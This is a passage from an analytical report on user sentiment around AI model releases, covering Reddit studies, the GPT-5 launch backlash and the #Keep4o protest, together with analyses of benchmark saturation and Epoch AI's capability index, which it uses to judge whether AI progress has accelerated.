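A language model running on the researchers' own computers extracted the names of AI models from each post. One researcher checked this by labelling 397 posts by hand, and the language model's output exactly matched 83% of the mentions in them.

For posts that named only one AI model, the language model also classified the attitude towards it as positive, neutral or negative. A post counted as positive only if the writer explicitly praised the model or reported a good experience with it. Announcements, questions and excitement about trying something new counted as neutral. To test the classifier, three people labelled 150 posts. Their agreement was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The classifier matched the majority label for 82% of the posts. It recognised criticism better than praise. It identified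 95% of the negative posts, but the human labellers judged about a third of the posts it labelled positive to be neutral or negative.

For each release, the researchers subtracted the share of positive or negative posts before the release date from the share after it, using equal periods on each side (46 days for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic and 25 for DeepSeek). The posts could be about any of the company's models, so the results describe the mood around all its products, not just the new one.

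| Release | Change in positive posts (percentage points) | Change in negative posts (percentage points) | Posts before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.9 | −3.6 | 5,460 / 6,725 |
| GPT-4o | −1.8 | +1.6 | 2,264 / 3,879 |
| o1 | +3.9 | −1.9 | 2,166 / 4,061 |
| GPT-4.5 | +3.5 | −1.6 | 5,019 / 6,770 |
| o3 | +1.2 | −1.6 | 6,910 / 9,890 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | 7,588 / 9,106 |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | −4.3 | 5,149 / 4,909 |
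| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | 1,058 / 3,128 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 | 3,371 / 2,695 |
| Claude 4.5 | +4.0 | −7.7 | 2,695 / 2,206 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | 119 / 2,253 |

The overall changes for GPT-4o and o3 were not statistically significant. Seventeen of the 35 releases showed a significant change, whereas chance alone would produce about two. The tests treat every post as independent, although the same people post repeatedly and discussions come in bursts, so some of the 17 may be weaker than they look.

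These reactions are a poor guide to how much a model had improved. OpenAI's o1 had almost the same effect on sentiment as GPT-4.5, although o1 was a large advance in mathematics and programming and many people regarded GPT-4.5 as a failure. GPT-5 scored higher than o3 on most tests but had the worst reception of any OpenAI model since the launch of ChatGPT.

Over the long term, sentiment in posts about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models moved in opposite directions, even though both companies' models became far more capable. The negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic, it fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% two years later.

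In the releases with the most extreme results, people were also reacting to other things, such as service problems. Posts about DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, suddenly increased about 19-fold, and many of the newcomers ran into errors and downtime because the service could not handle the demand. Posts that compared R1 with other models were much more favourable, and some users admired its engineering and low price. There were only 119 earlier posts, so the exact size of the change is also uncertain.

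Claude 4 was the best received of the releases that the researchers examined closely. The same day, Anthropic opened Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to the public after an early version with a waiting list. Rahimzadeh and colleagues link the good reception to how well the model suited this tool, so some of the enthusiasm was for a product that people could finally use. Complaints about price and usage limits still increased.

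### The features missing from GPT-4o

The researchers also sorted the posts by theme. They used a language model to generate themes for batches of about a thousand posts, then merged duplicates until 236 remained. One theme, "expectation gap", covers posts in which a model's abilities or safety filters don't match what the user expected. After the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of posts with this theme rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change for any theme in the study.

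When the researchers read a sample of the posts behind that figure, they found that most of the complaints were about features OpenAI had demonstrated but not yet released, so the figure is not good evidence that GPT-4o was a weak model. People had watched GPT-4o hold a natural spoken conversation, respond to interruptions and react to a camera image, then opened ChatGPT and found these features missing or limited. One subscriber reported asking the model every day whether it could use the camera yet. Posts about access and about pricing each rose by a further 7.1 points, as people tried to work out who would get the features and when.

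OpenAI's announcement had in effect led users to expect features that the product did not yet have. The missing features reflect OpenAI's release schedule much more than the rate of progress, since the company had already shown the technology working.

The theme figures are less reliable than the sentiment figures. To save computing time, the researchers scored each post only against the themes proposed for its own batch, so a theme can grow or shrink partly because of how they divided the posts. Several themes also overlap. After GPT-5, for example, "hype vs performance disappointment" rose by 8.8 points while "feature expectation gap" fell by 4.1. The GPT-4o result is more convincing than most because the change was large and the reasons for it are clear from the sampled posts.

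### The launch of GPT-5

When OpenAI presented GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025, one bar chart gave a lower score a taller bar than a higher one. KnowTechie reports that Altman called it a "mega chart screwup" and that OpenAI's blog post contained the correct charts. Jokes about the mistake spread quickly, although it had no bearing on the model.

A more serious fault affected the router, which was supposed to send difficult questions to the reasoning model. According to VentureBeat, Altman said that the router was "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users posted examples of GPT-5 failing at simple math problems such as 5.9 = x + 5.11. ChatGPT did not yet show which model had answered, so users could not easily tell whether the reasoning model had made a mistake or had never received the question.

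Subscribers also objected to the message limits. On 8 August, OpenAI promised to double them for Plus subscribers. Two days later, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman said paying users could expect 3,000 reasoning messages a week.

The largest protest was about the loss of older models. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes release notes in which OpenAI listed eight models it was retiring, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. These models disappeared from a user's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived there. OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing model menu with automatic selection. Willison thought the menu had been a problem because it led many people to stay with GPT-4o and miss a year of improvements. But the change also removed the choice for people who had picked their model deliberately.

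Altman gave way the next day, saying in a Reddit question session on 8 August that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that removing GPT-4o without a transition had been "a miss" (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). Altman later told reporters that "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Fortune, 2025).

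### The #Keep4o protest

Many people who wanted GPT-4o back used the hashtag #Keep4o on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag that X's search returned for 6–14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and labelled it with up to ten codes, such as treating the model as a companion or using it to automate work.

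About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, about 13% expressed reliance on it as a tool, which Lai calls instrumental dependency, and about 6% expressed both. The 13% figure may overstate how much of the protest was practical, because the code for productivity and automation applied to only 55 posts (3.7%). Most of the instrumental group apparently came from a broader code about feeling respected and understood.

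Some users described the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as a bereavement, and one wrote that without GPT-4o their companion, Rui, no longer existed. Others had built their work around how GPT-4o usually responded and found GPT-5 less creative. One user, whose post began "I don't care if your new model is smarter," could have accepted all of OpenAI's published benchmark results and still been angry.

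Lai also tested whether the loss of choice helped turn private disappointment into a public campaign. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The two groups did not clearly differ in their use of language about grief and friendship. The result is only a correlation, and the word lists for complaints about choice found only about a tenth of the posts that human readers had identified. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by leaving GPT-4o in the menu.

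The protest continued for months after the launch. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Many people had formed habits around GPT-4o because it had been the default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original ChatGPT model. The campaign also took up new complaints. In late September, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected.

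Negative posts fell by 4.3 points after GPT-5.1 was released in November, less than half the rise that had followed GPT-5. The fall may partly reflect the second dispute dying down, because the 46-day comparison period before GPT-5.1 began around 27 September, just as Turley made his statement. Posts about removed features fell by 9.2 points and posts about censorship and other limitations by 10.6, while complaints about technical problems and content moderation increased. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call the change a partial recovery and attribute it to less anger rather than new enthusiasm.

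People can be attached to an old model even when its successor is well received. Platformer reports that about 200 people held a funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco on 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5 came out. Claude 3's replacement, Claude 4, had been well received on Reddit.

### Three complaints about GPT-5

People who said they were disappointed with GPT-5 could have meant at least three things: that it was little better than earlier models, that they had lost a model they liked, or that they had trouble with the service. The table matches each complaint with the closest themes in the Reddit study.

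| Complaint | Closest theme | Change after GPT-5 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not much better | Hype vs performance disappointment | +8.8 |
| A familiar model has gone | Feature removal frustration | +6.8 |
| The service works badly | Performance decline perception | +9.3 |
| The service works badly | Inconsistent behaviour frustration | +5.9 |

The match is imperfect, since a post about declining performance could refer to the broken router or to GPT-5's writing style. The figures also can't be added together, because one post can belong to several themes. But they show that all three complaints increased at about the same time, and that disappointment with the model's ability was only part of the reaction.

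Only the first complaint is relevant to whether AI progress had slowed. Removing GPT-4o could have caused the same protest however good or bad the new model was, and OpenAI could have avoided it by keeping the old models. The router failure was a one-day fault in a single product.

The complaints are sometimes hard to separate, because people who missed GPT-4o often said that it wrote better. If they were right, GPT-5 was worse for them at something they cared about. The evidence on writing is mixed. Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly superior to OpenAI's earlier models at both creative writing and programming. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 90.3 on a creative-writing benchmark, against 87.7 for o3. One Reddit user, however, compared asking GPT-5 to write with "asking a math professor to be Emily Dickinson". People prefer different styles, so a higher average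 score doesn't mean that a particular person will like the result.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested a related claim, that the models after GPT-4o had become cold, and its title gives the answer.

Calcalist's *AI plateau?* (2025) shows how easily complaints about losing a model can be confused with complaints about slow progress. The article describes the return of GPT-4o as an indirect admission that GPT-5 was not a major advance, then asks whether generative AI is close to its limits. But Altman said OpenAI brought the model back because people were attached to it and had built their work around it. The article also says GPT-4o was more than two years old, when it was 15 months old. This error makes the model's return seem like stronger evidence of a standstill than it was.

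Simon Willison, who had tested GPT-5 for two weeks before its launch, wrote in his series of posts about it that it was "not a dramatic departure" from earlier models, but he still called it his new favourite.

### Complaints that a model has got worse

In the weeks or months after a model's release, users often say it has gotten worse. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, Amodei argued that people are excited when a new model comes out and become more aware of its limitations as they use it, so it seems to get worse even if it hasn't changed.

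The Reddit data partly fit this account. In the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose steadily and the share of positive posts fell. But OpenAI also released GPT-4 Turbo during that time, and new people kept joining the forums, so familiarity is only one possible cause. Some users expect from the start that a model will get worse. When Claude Opus 4.1 came out, one user advised others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic degraded it.

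Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded, but that a faulty software update did reduce the quality of some Opus 4.1 answers for 56.5 hours in late August 2025. The update changed the system that runs the model, not the model itself. Anthropic also introduced weekly usage limits that month. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute most of the 6.4-point rise in negative posts after Claude 4.1 to the faulty update and the new limits.

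The bad period also made the next release look better. The study's baseline for Claude 4.5 is the period after Claude 4.1, when the share of negative posts was unusually high. That share fell by 7.7 points after Claude 4.5, but by only 1.3 points over the two releases together.

A company can also change a product's settings without introducing a fault. In early March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" in Claude Code to medium, so that Claude used fewer tokens per request. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many programmers then complained of ignored instructions and careless mistakes. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, found that Claude was reading fewer files before editing code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic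 had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening Claude to free computing power for its next, larger model, Mythos, but the company denied this. Claude Code users could restore the higher effort setting themselves, so the best performance available to them had not necessarily fallen. But the lower default doesn't explain every complaint. In a post on X reported by Nolan, a Microsoft researcher made much the same complaint, although he had set the effort to its maximum.

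Training can also cause a real decline when a developer improves one behaviour and accidentally worsens another. Amodei gave the example of models that talked too much. If developers penalise long answers crudely, the model may replace part of a program with a note that the rest of the code goes there, and users then call it lazy. He said that suspicions about companies saving on computing power were wrong in this case. He had an interest in saying so, as the head of a company facing those suspicions, but his explanation is plausible.

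### Whether Reddit represents the public

People who post about AI on Reddit are probably more technical than most users and quicker to adopt new products. Very few users post. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out, and the study's figures for the following 46 days are based on 9,106 posts, or one for every 77,000 users. The #Keep4o sample is narrower still, with posts from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them.

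Reddit posts were also more often negative than positive (38% against 20% of classified posts across the whole study). Even in forums devoted to Claude, posts about Anthropic's models were negative more often than in other forums (36.7% against 28.7%).

Comparing posts before and after a release removes part of this bias. Even if Reddit users are always harsher than the public, the change in their opinions may still be informative. The comparison works less well when a release attracts different people, as DeepSeek R1 did, or when an angry minority starts posting more often. The researchers counted posts, not people, so someone who complained ten times could count ten times.

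Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the loudest complaints on social media differ greatly from what most users care about. Usage figures from the GPT-5 launch seem to support him, but they come from OpenAI itself, and heavy use doesn't show that people were satisfied. OODA Loop quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI's API traffic doubled within 48 hours and that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day. Many of them were probably trying GPT-5 out of curiosity, and free users could not go back to GPT-4o even if they preferred it.

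## Which earlier model and which test a new model is compared with

Many people who complained about GPT-5 said it was little better than earlier models. Whether they were right depended on which earlier model they meant. Some compared it with the original GPT-4 because of the name. Others compared it with GPT-4o (the default model until then), the reasoning model o3, or rival companies' newest models.

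On the same two benchmarks, these comparisons give very different results:

| GPT-5 compared with | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 35.7% → 88.4% | – |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 53.6% → 88.4% | 33.2% → 74.9% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 83.3% → 88.4% | 69.1% → 74.9% |
| Rivals on sale in August 2025 | About level with Gemini and Grok | Behind Claude Opus 4 |

The GPT-5 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). The 88.4% is for GPT-5 pro, the version that thinks longest, so the GPQA column slightly overstates the ordinary model's score. For the last row, Wildeford cites independent tests by Epoch AI, and SWE-bench (2025), the programming benchmark, ran GPT-5 at its default settings.

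GPT-5 pro scored 53 points higher than GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, but only 5 points higher than o3. On a different test, the improvement over o3 can be the larger one. OpenAI measured factual errors on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web search turned on. GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain an error than GPT-4o's, and answers from its reasoning model were about 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. An o3 user who cared most about accuracy could therefore have noticed a larger improvement than a GPT-4o user did.

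All of these comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things. The gain since GPT-4 shows how much OpenAI's models improved in 29 months. The gain over o3 covers less than four months and shows a subscriber whether the new model is worth using. A comparison with rivals shows which company is ahead but not how fast the field is improving, because companies that improve at the same rate stay level whether that rate is high or low.

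OpenAI's charts compare GPT-5 with the August 2025 version of GPT-4o rather than the original, so they leave out any improvement from more than a year of updates to GPT-4o.

### What most ChatGPT users had been using

On 10 August 2025, Altman posted figures on the share of users using reasoning models each day. Since GPT-5 came out, it had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. Willison (2025) commented that this showed how few people had used the old model menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

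If about 98% of users had free accounts, as Wildeford estimated, about 1% of all users were using a reasoning model on a typical day before the launch. Three days after the launch, the share was about 7%.

Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) argues that these figures explain why the public's reaction to GPT-5 was so far from what OpenAI expected. But it reports the 1% as the share of free users who had queried a reasoning model before GPT-5. Altman's figures were daily, so more people than that must have tried one at some point. For example, if every subscriber who used reasoning models did so only one day a week, a daily figure of 7% could represent about half of all subscribers. Free users also had limited access to reasoning models, so their low figure doesn't show that they weren't interested. Outsiders can't check Altman's numbers, which he gave to explain why OpenAI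 was raising its message limits.

Still, most users had probably never formed an opinion of o1 or o3, so GPT-5 could have given them the gains from several releases at once.

However, many free users probably saw little of this gain, because GPT-5's fast model answered most of their questions. Mowshowitz considered that model "not much better than GPT-4o" except that it had a different personality and flattered users less, but he called the reasoning model a substantial upgrade over o3. By Altman's figures, only 7% of free users used reasoning on a given day just after the launch. That share may have grown later, since OpenAI had warned that full reasoning could take a few days to reach free accounts.

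OpenAI partly reversed the change four months later. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that on 11 December OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users to a reasoning model and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* suggests that most people did not want to wait longer for answers. After the change, free users who kept the default settings were comparing one fast model with another, so they would notice progress in reasoning only if the fast models improved too.

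### Whether critics judged GPT-4 and GPT-5 by the same standard

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete that critics had judged GPT-4 and GPT-5 by different standards. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-3, which was 34 months older, but compared GPT-5 with models that competitors had released in the previous few months. When GPT-5 didn't beat all of them at everything, the critics concluded that progress was slowing.

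Lovely wrote that GPT-4 would be "dead on arrival" if it came out in August 2025. GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of leading benchmarks, compared with 69 for GPT-5, and at least 136 newer models scored higher than it did. Processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. The longest input grew from 33,000 tokens to 400,000.

Lovely is right that a fair comparison of whole-number versions has to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4. But this doesn't fully explain why GPT-4 felt like a bigger advance. GPT-4 was a larger improvement over what ChatGPT subscribers could already use. In March 2023, most people compared it with GPT-3.5, and by METR's time horizons that step was much larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

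Lovely accepts that the step from GPT-3.5 may be the most relevant one, since it astonished early users. Comparing each model with its immediate predecessor is consistent, but the result depends on OpenAI's release schedule as well as its technical progress.

### How saturation shrinks later gains

Lovely asked a New Scientist journalist which benchmarks showed a smaller gain from GPT-5 than from GPT-4, and the journalist named MMLU and HumanEval. The table also includes SWE-bench Verified, which Lovely gave as a counterexample.

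| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | A few points higher |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |

GPT-4 gained 42 points on MMLU, leaving only 14 to gain, so no later model could improve as much on that test, however capable it was. The same is true of HumanEval, where GPT-4 gained 67 points and left 33.

If progress is measured by the proportional reduction in errors instead, GPT-5 made the larger advance on HumanEval. GPT-4 reduced the share of failed problems from 100% to 33%, a factor of three, and GPT-5 reduced it from 33% to 6.6%, a factor of five. On MMLU, GPT-4's advance is still the larger one. It cut errors from 56% to 14%, a factor of four, while o3, which scored 93% according to Epoch AI, halved them again.

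A simple model shows why the same improvement can produce such different gains. Suppose that every problem on a test has difficulty b, and that a model with ability a solves each one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If ability increases by 2, a model that starts 2 below the test's difficulty goes from 12% to 50%. One that starts 2 above it goes from 88% to 98%, and one that starts 6 below it goes from 0.2% to 1.8%. A test therefore shows large gains only while models are passing through the middle of its range.

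Models' scores can also be in the wrong order when they are near the maximum. Epoch reports that o4-mini, a small model from April 2025, scored 99% on HumanEval, higher than GPT-5's 93.4%. Different test conditions may explain this, but few people would conclude that o4-mini was better at programming.

Researchers responded to saturation by creating harder tests. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) describes how a group at Princeton introduced the original SWE-bench in October 2023, when no system could solve more than about 2% of its problems. Less than three years later, its Verified subset was saturated too. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results from a testing company that ran nearly every model with the same simple software:

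| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% |

A programmer comparing models on this test would have seen almost no gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 but a gain of 27 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

SWE-bench Verified had also appeared to stall. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI asked engineers to review 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. One problem required a function name that the description never mentioned. If the flawed problems were all impossible to solve, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

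Later models scored far above 84%, so they must have solved most of the flawed problems. They may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the published solutions. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. The scores are therefore weak evidence that progress in programming slowed during the slow period, or that skill grew during the last part of the rise.

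### Epoch AI's comparison of the two generations

Epoch AI compared the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Most tests on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 came out, so Epoch used different tests for each generation. To capture "perceived progress", it chose tests that people in AI cited widely at the time, especially ones on which the earlier model had struggled. For each test, it subtracted the earlier model's score from the later one's. It found dramatic improvements in both generations.

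Epoch could not find scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests, so it used later versions. For GPQA Diamond and the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, it used an update from June 2023. For a mock version of the AIME mathematics exam, it used a GPT-4 Turbo model from April 2024, more than a year newer than GPT-4. The comparisons leave out any progress OpenAI made between the original GPT-4 and these versions, so Epoch describes the results as a loose lower bound on the full gain.

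Epoch calls its method naive and says that comparing progress across several tests is subjective without a much more thorough statistical analysis. It also warns that its percentage-point gains don't account for saturation.

Choosing tests by popularity also favours those that show large gains, in both generations. People tend to cite a benchmark while scores on it are rising and lose interest once it is saturated, and a test on which models make no progress may never become popular.

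### Tests that the older model almost always failed

When an earlier model scores near zero on a test, the next model can hardly score lower, but it will not necessarily score much higher, because the test may be too hard for it too. If a researcher picks the test after seeing the new model's score, however, the comparison will probably overstate how much the model improved in general.

A more specific problem with Lovely's SWE-bench example is that GPT-4 Turbo's 2.8% partly reflects the software around the model. In that test, a search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model had to write a fix in one attempt without running any code. *SWE-agent* (2024) instead let the same model search the project, edit files, run programs and try again, and the model's score on the full SWE-bench rose from 1.3% to 12.5%. *UTBoost* (2025) reproduces the public leaderboard for SWE-bench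 Verified, which lists GPT-4 Turbo at 2.8% with the search program and 22.4% with SWE-agent.

GPT-5's 65% appears to come from the SWE-bench team's own run, in which the model could also execute commands and see the results. Starting from GPT-4 Turbo's score with SWE-agent reduces the gain from 62 points to 43, about a third less. The ratio shrinks much more, because GPT-4 Turbo's score with the search program was near zero. GPT-5 solved 23 times as many problems as GPT-4 Turbo did with the search program, but only about three times as many as GPT-4 Turbo did with SWE-agent.

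The 22.4% is not an exact match either. The SWE-bench team gave GPT-5 little more than a command line, while SWE-agent has special tools for viewing and editing files. The results for GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems, show how much this matters:

| Software used with GPT-4 Turbo | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Search program, one attempt | 2.7% |
| Command line only | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% |
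| CodeR, a later agent | 28.3% |

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites the first and last of these figures as a reason to keep testing models after release, because better software can make an existing model more capable. With only a command line, GPT-4 Turbo would probably have scored between 2.8% and 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and with the best software of 2024 it might have scored higher. The first score is the better baseline for judging how much a new model improved, and the second for judging how much a customer gained.

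GPT-5's score also varies by source. The SWE-bench team measured 65%, Vals AI measured 69.0%, and OpenAI reported 74.9% on the 477 problems it could run. This 10-point range is wider than the gain of about six points between OpenAI's scores for o3 and GPT-5, so taking the two models' scores from different sources could erase that gain or more than double it.

The objection therefore weakens the most dramatic figures, but a gain of around 43 points is still large. The gain on GPQA Diamond was also large, from 35.7% for GPT-4 to 88.4% for GPT-5 pro. GPT-4 had not started near zero on that test, and its score was above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The objection applies equally to the previous generation, since GPT-3 solved no HumanEval problems. Tests that the older model mostly failed can show that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were both major advances on their whole-number predecessors,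 but not which advance was larger.

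## Measuring progress without relying on names or release dates

Few single tests can measure both GPT-4 and GPT-5 well. The ECI instead links tests through the models that took them. Suppose one model took tests 1 and 2, and another took tests 2 and 3. The first model's scores help show how tests 1 and 2 compare in difficulty, and the second model's do the same for tests 2 and 3. With enough of these links, all three tests can go on one scale, and so can models that never took the same test.

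Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### How the index works

The expected score of a model on a test follows the same curve as in the saturation example, with a slope added for each test:

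expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a programming test, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ:

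| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, where p is the score. Suppose model A took only ARC-AGI and scored 25%. Its capability is 145.4 − 1.10/0.21, or about 140. Model B took only WeirdML and scored 59%, so its capability is 145.4 + 0.36/0.08, or about 150. Model B is about 10 points ahead, although the two models have no test in common.

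Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer program estimates them together with the models' capabilities, looking for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch does not use a model's release date, developer or training compute, so calling a model GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.6 would not change its score.

The units are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was new.

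A single number can't describe a model fully, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. More recently, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 overall. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

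### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

Epoch originally found the single set of values that best fitted the scores, and estimated the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on resampled data. On 4 November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch now reports a model's ECI as the average of its range, with a 90% credible interval. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* cites better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the change.

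The new method estimates each benchmark's noise separately and gives noisier benchmarks less influence. It also assumes that scores vary most around 50% and less near 0% or 100%. If a benchmark's typical error is 10 percentage points for a model expected to score 50%, it is 6 points for one expected to score 90%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, which excludes models tested only on benchmarks that are far too easy or too hard for them.

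The method generates thousands of complete sets of plausible scores, so a researcher can judge whether one model is ahead of another by counting how often it leads across these sets. This is more reliable than checking whether the two models' intervals overlap, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty can shift both models' scores in the same direction.

Epoch recalculates every score when new results arrive, so a model's ECI can change even if the model stays the same. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's analysis but 169 in the 11 November issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The difference could come from new data, the new method or both. GPT-5 gained about three points over o3, so mixing scores from different versions of the index can create or hide a difference as large as the gain from one release to the next.

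### Whether progress accelerated

Epoch AI used the index to test whether progress had sped up, with data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 models that set a record and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best fit put the breakpoint on 8 April 2024. The record rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it.

The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, so a speed-up is likely. Its timing is much less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The early data are also limited. GPT-3.5's score, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 104 to 122. Epoch also didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve in this analysis, so progress may have sped up gradually.

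Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the results of later models. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

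WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

Companies were also releasing models more often during this period, which could make progress look faster than it was. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways:

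| Method | What it counts | How release timing can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting releases | Every model that beat all earlier ones | A period with many records supplies more data points and has more weight |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Companies' naming decisions determine which models count |
| Daily best | The highest score available on each day | A long wait looks like a standstill, and a change to shorter waits looks like extra progress |
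| Daily interpolated | A straight line from each record to the next | A delayed release still moves the line |

The daily best score depends partly on how often models are released. Suppose the technology improves steadily by 12 points a year. If a new model comes out once a year, the best available model starts level with the technology and falls 12 points behind before the next release, so it is 6 points behind on average. With monthly releases, it is half a point behind on average. Changing from yearly to monthly releases therefore adds 5.5 points to the average daily best, with no change in the technology. Interpolation removes this effect because it spreads each gain over the whole period between releases.

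Early in the record, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted just over three months.

Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four methods, so shorter intervals between releases cannot by themselves explain the acceleration. This agreement supports the acceleration but not the exact rates of 8 and 15 points a year, which come from record-setting releases only. In an update using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch put the rates at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

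However, the three measures that sped up are not fully independent. All depend heavily on programming or mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, so progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

### Comparing the best models on fixed dates

A reader can make a simpler comparison without fitting any curves. It takes two dates, the best model available on each, and the time between them:

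rate = (later best score − earlier best score) / years between the dates

The table does this for 10 August in three successive years and for 10 November 2026. The GPT-4 score is from Epoch's September 2026 data and the Fable 5.2 score is from *The Epoch Brief*. The other two models define the scale, so their scores are the same in every version.

| Date | Best available model | ECI | Points a year since the previous date |
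|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 | – |
| 10 August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 4 |
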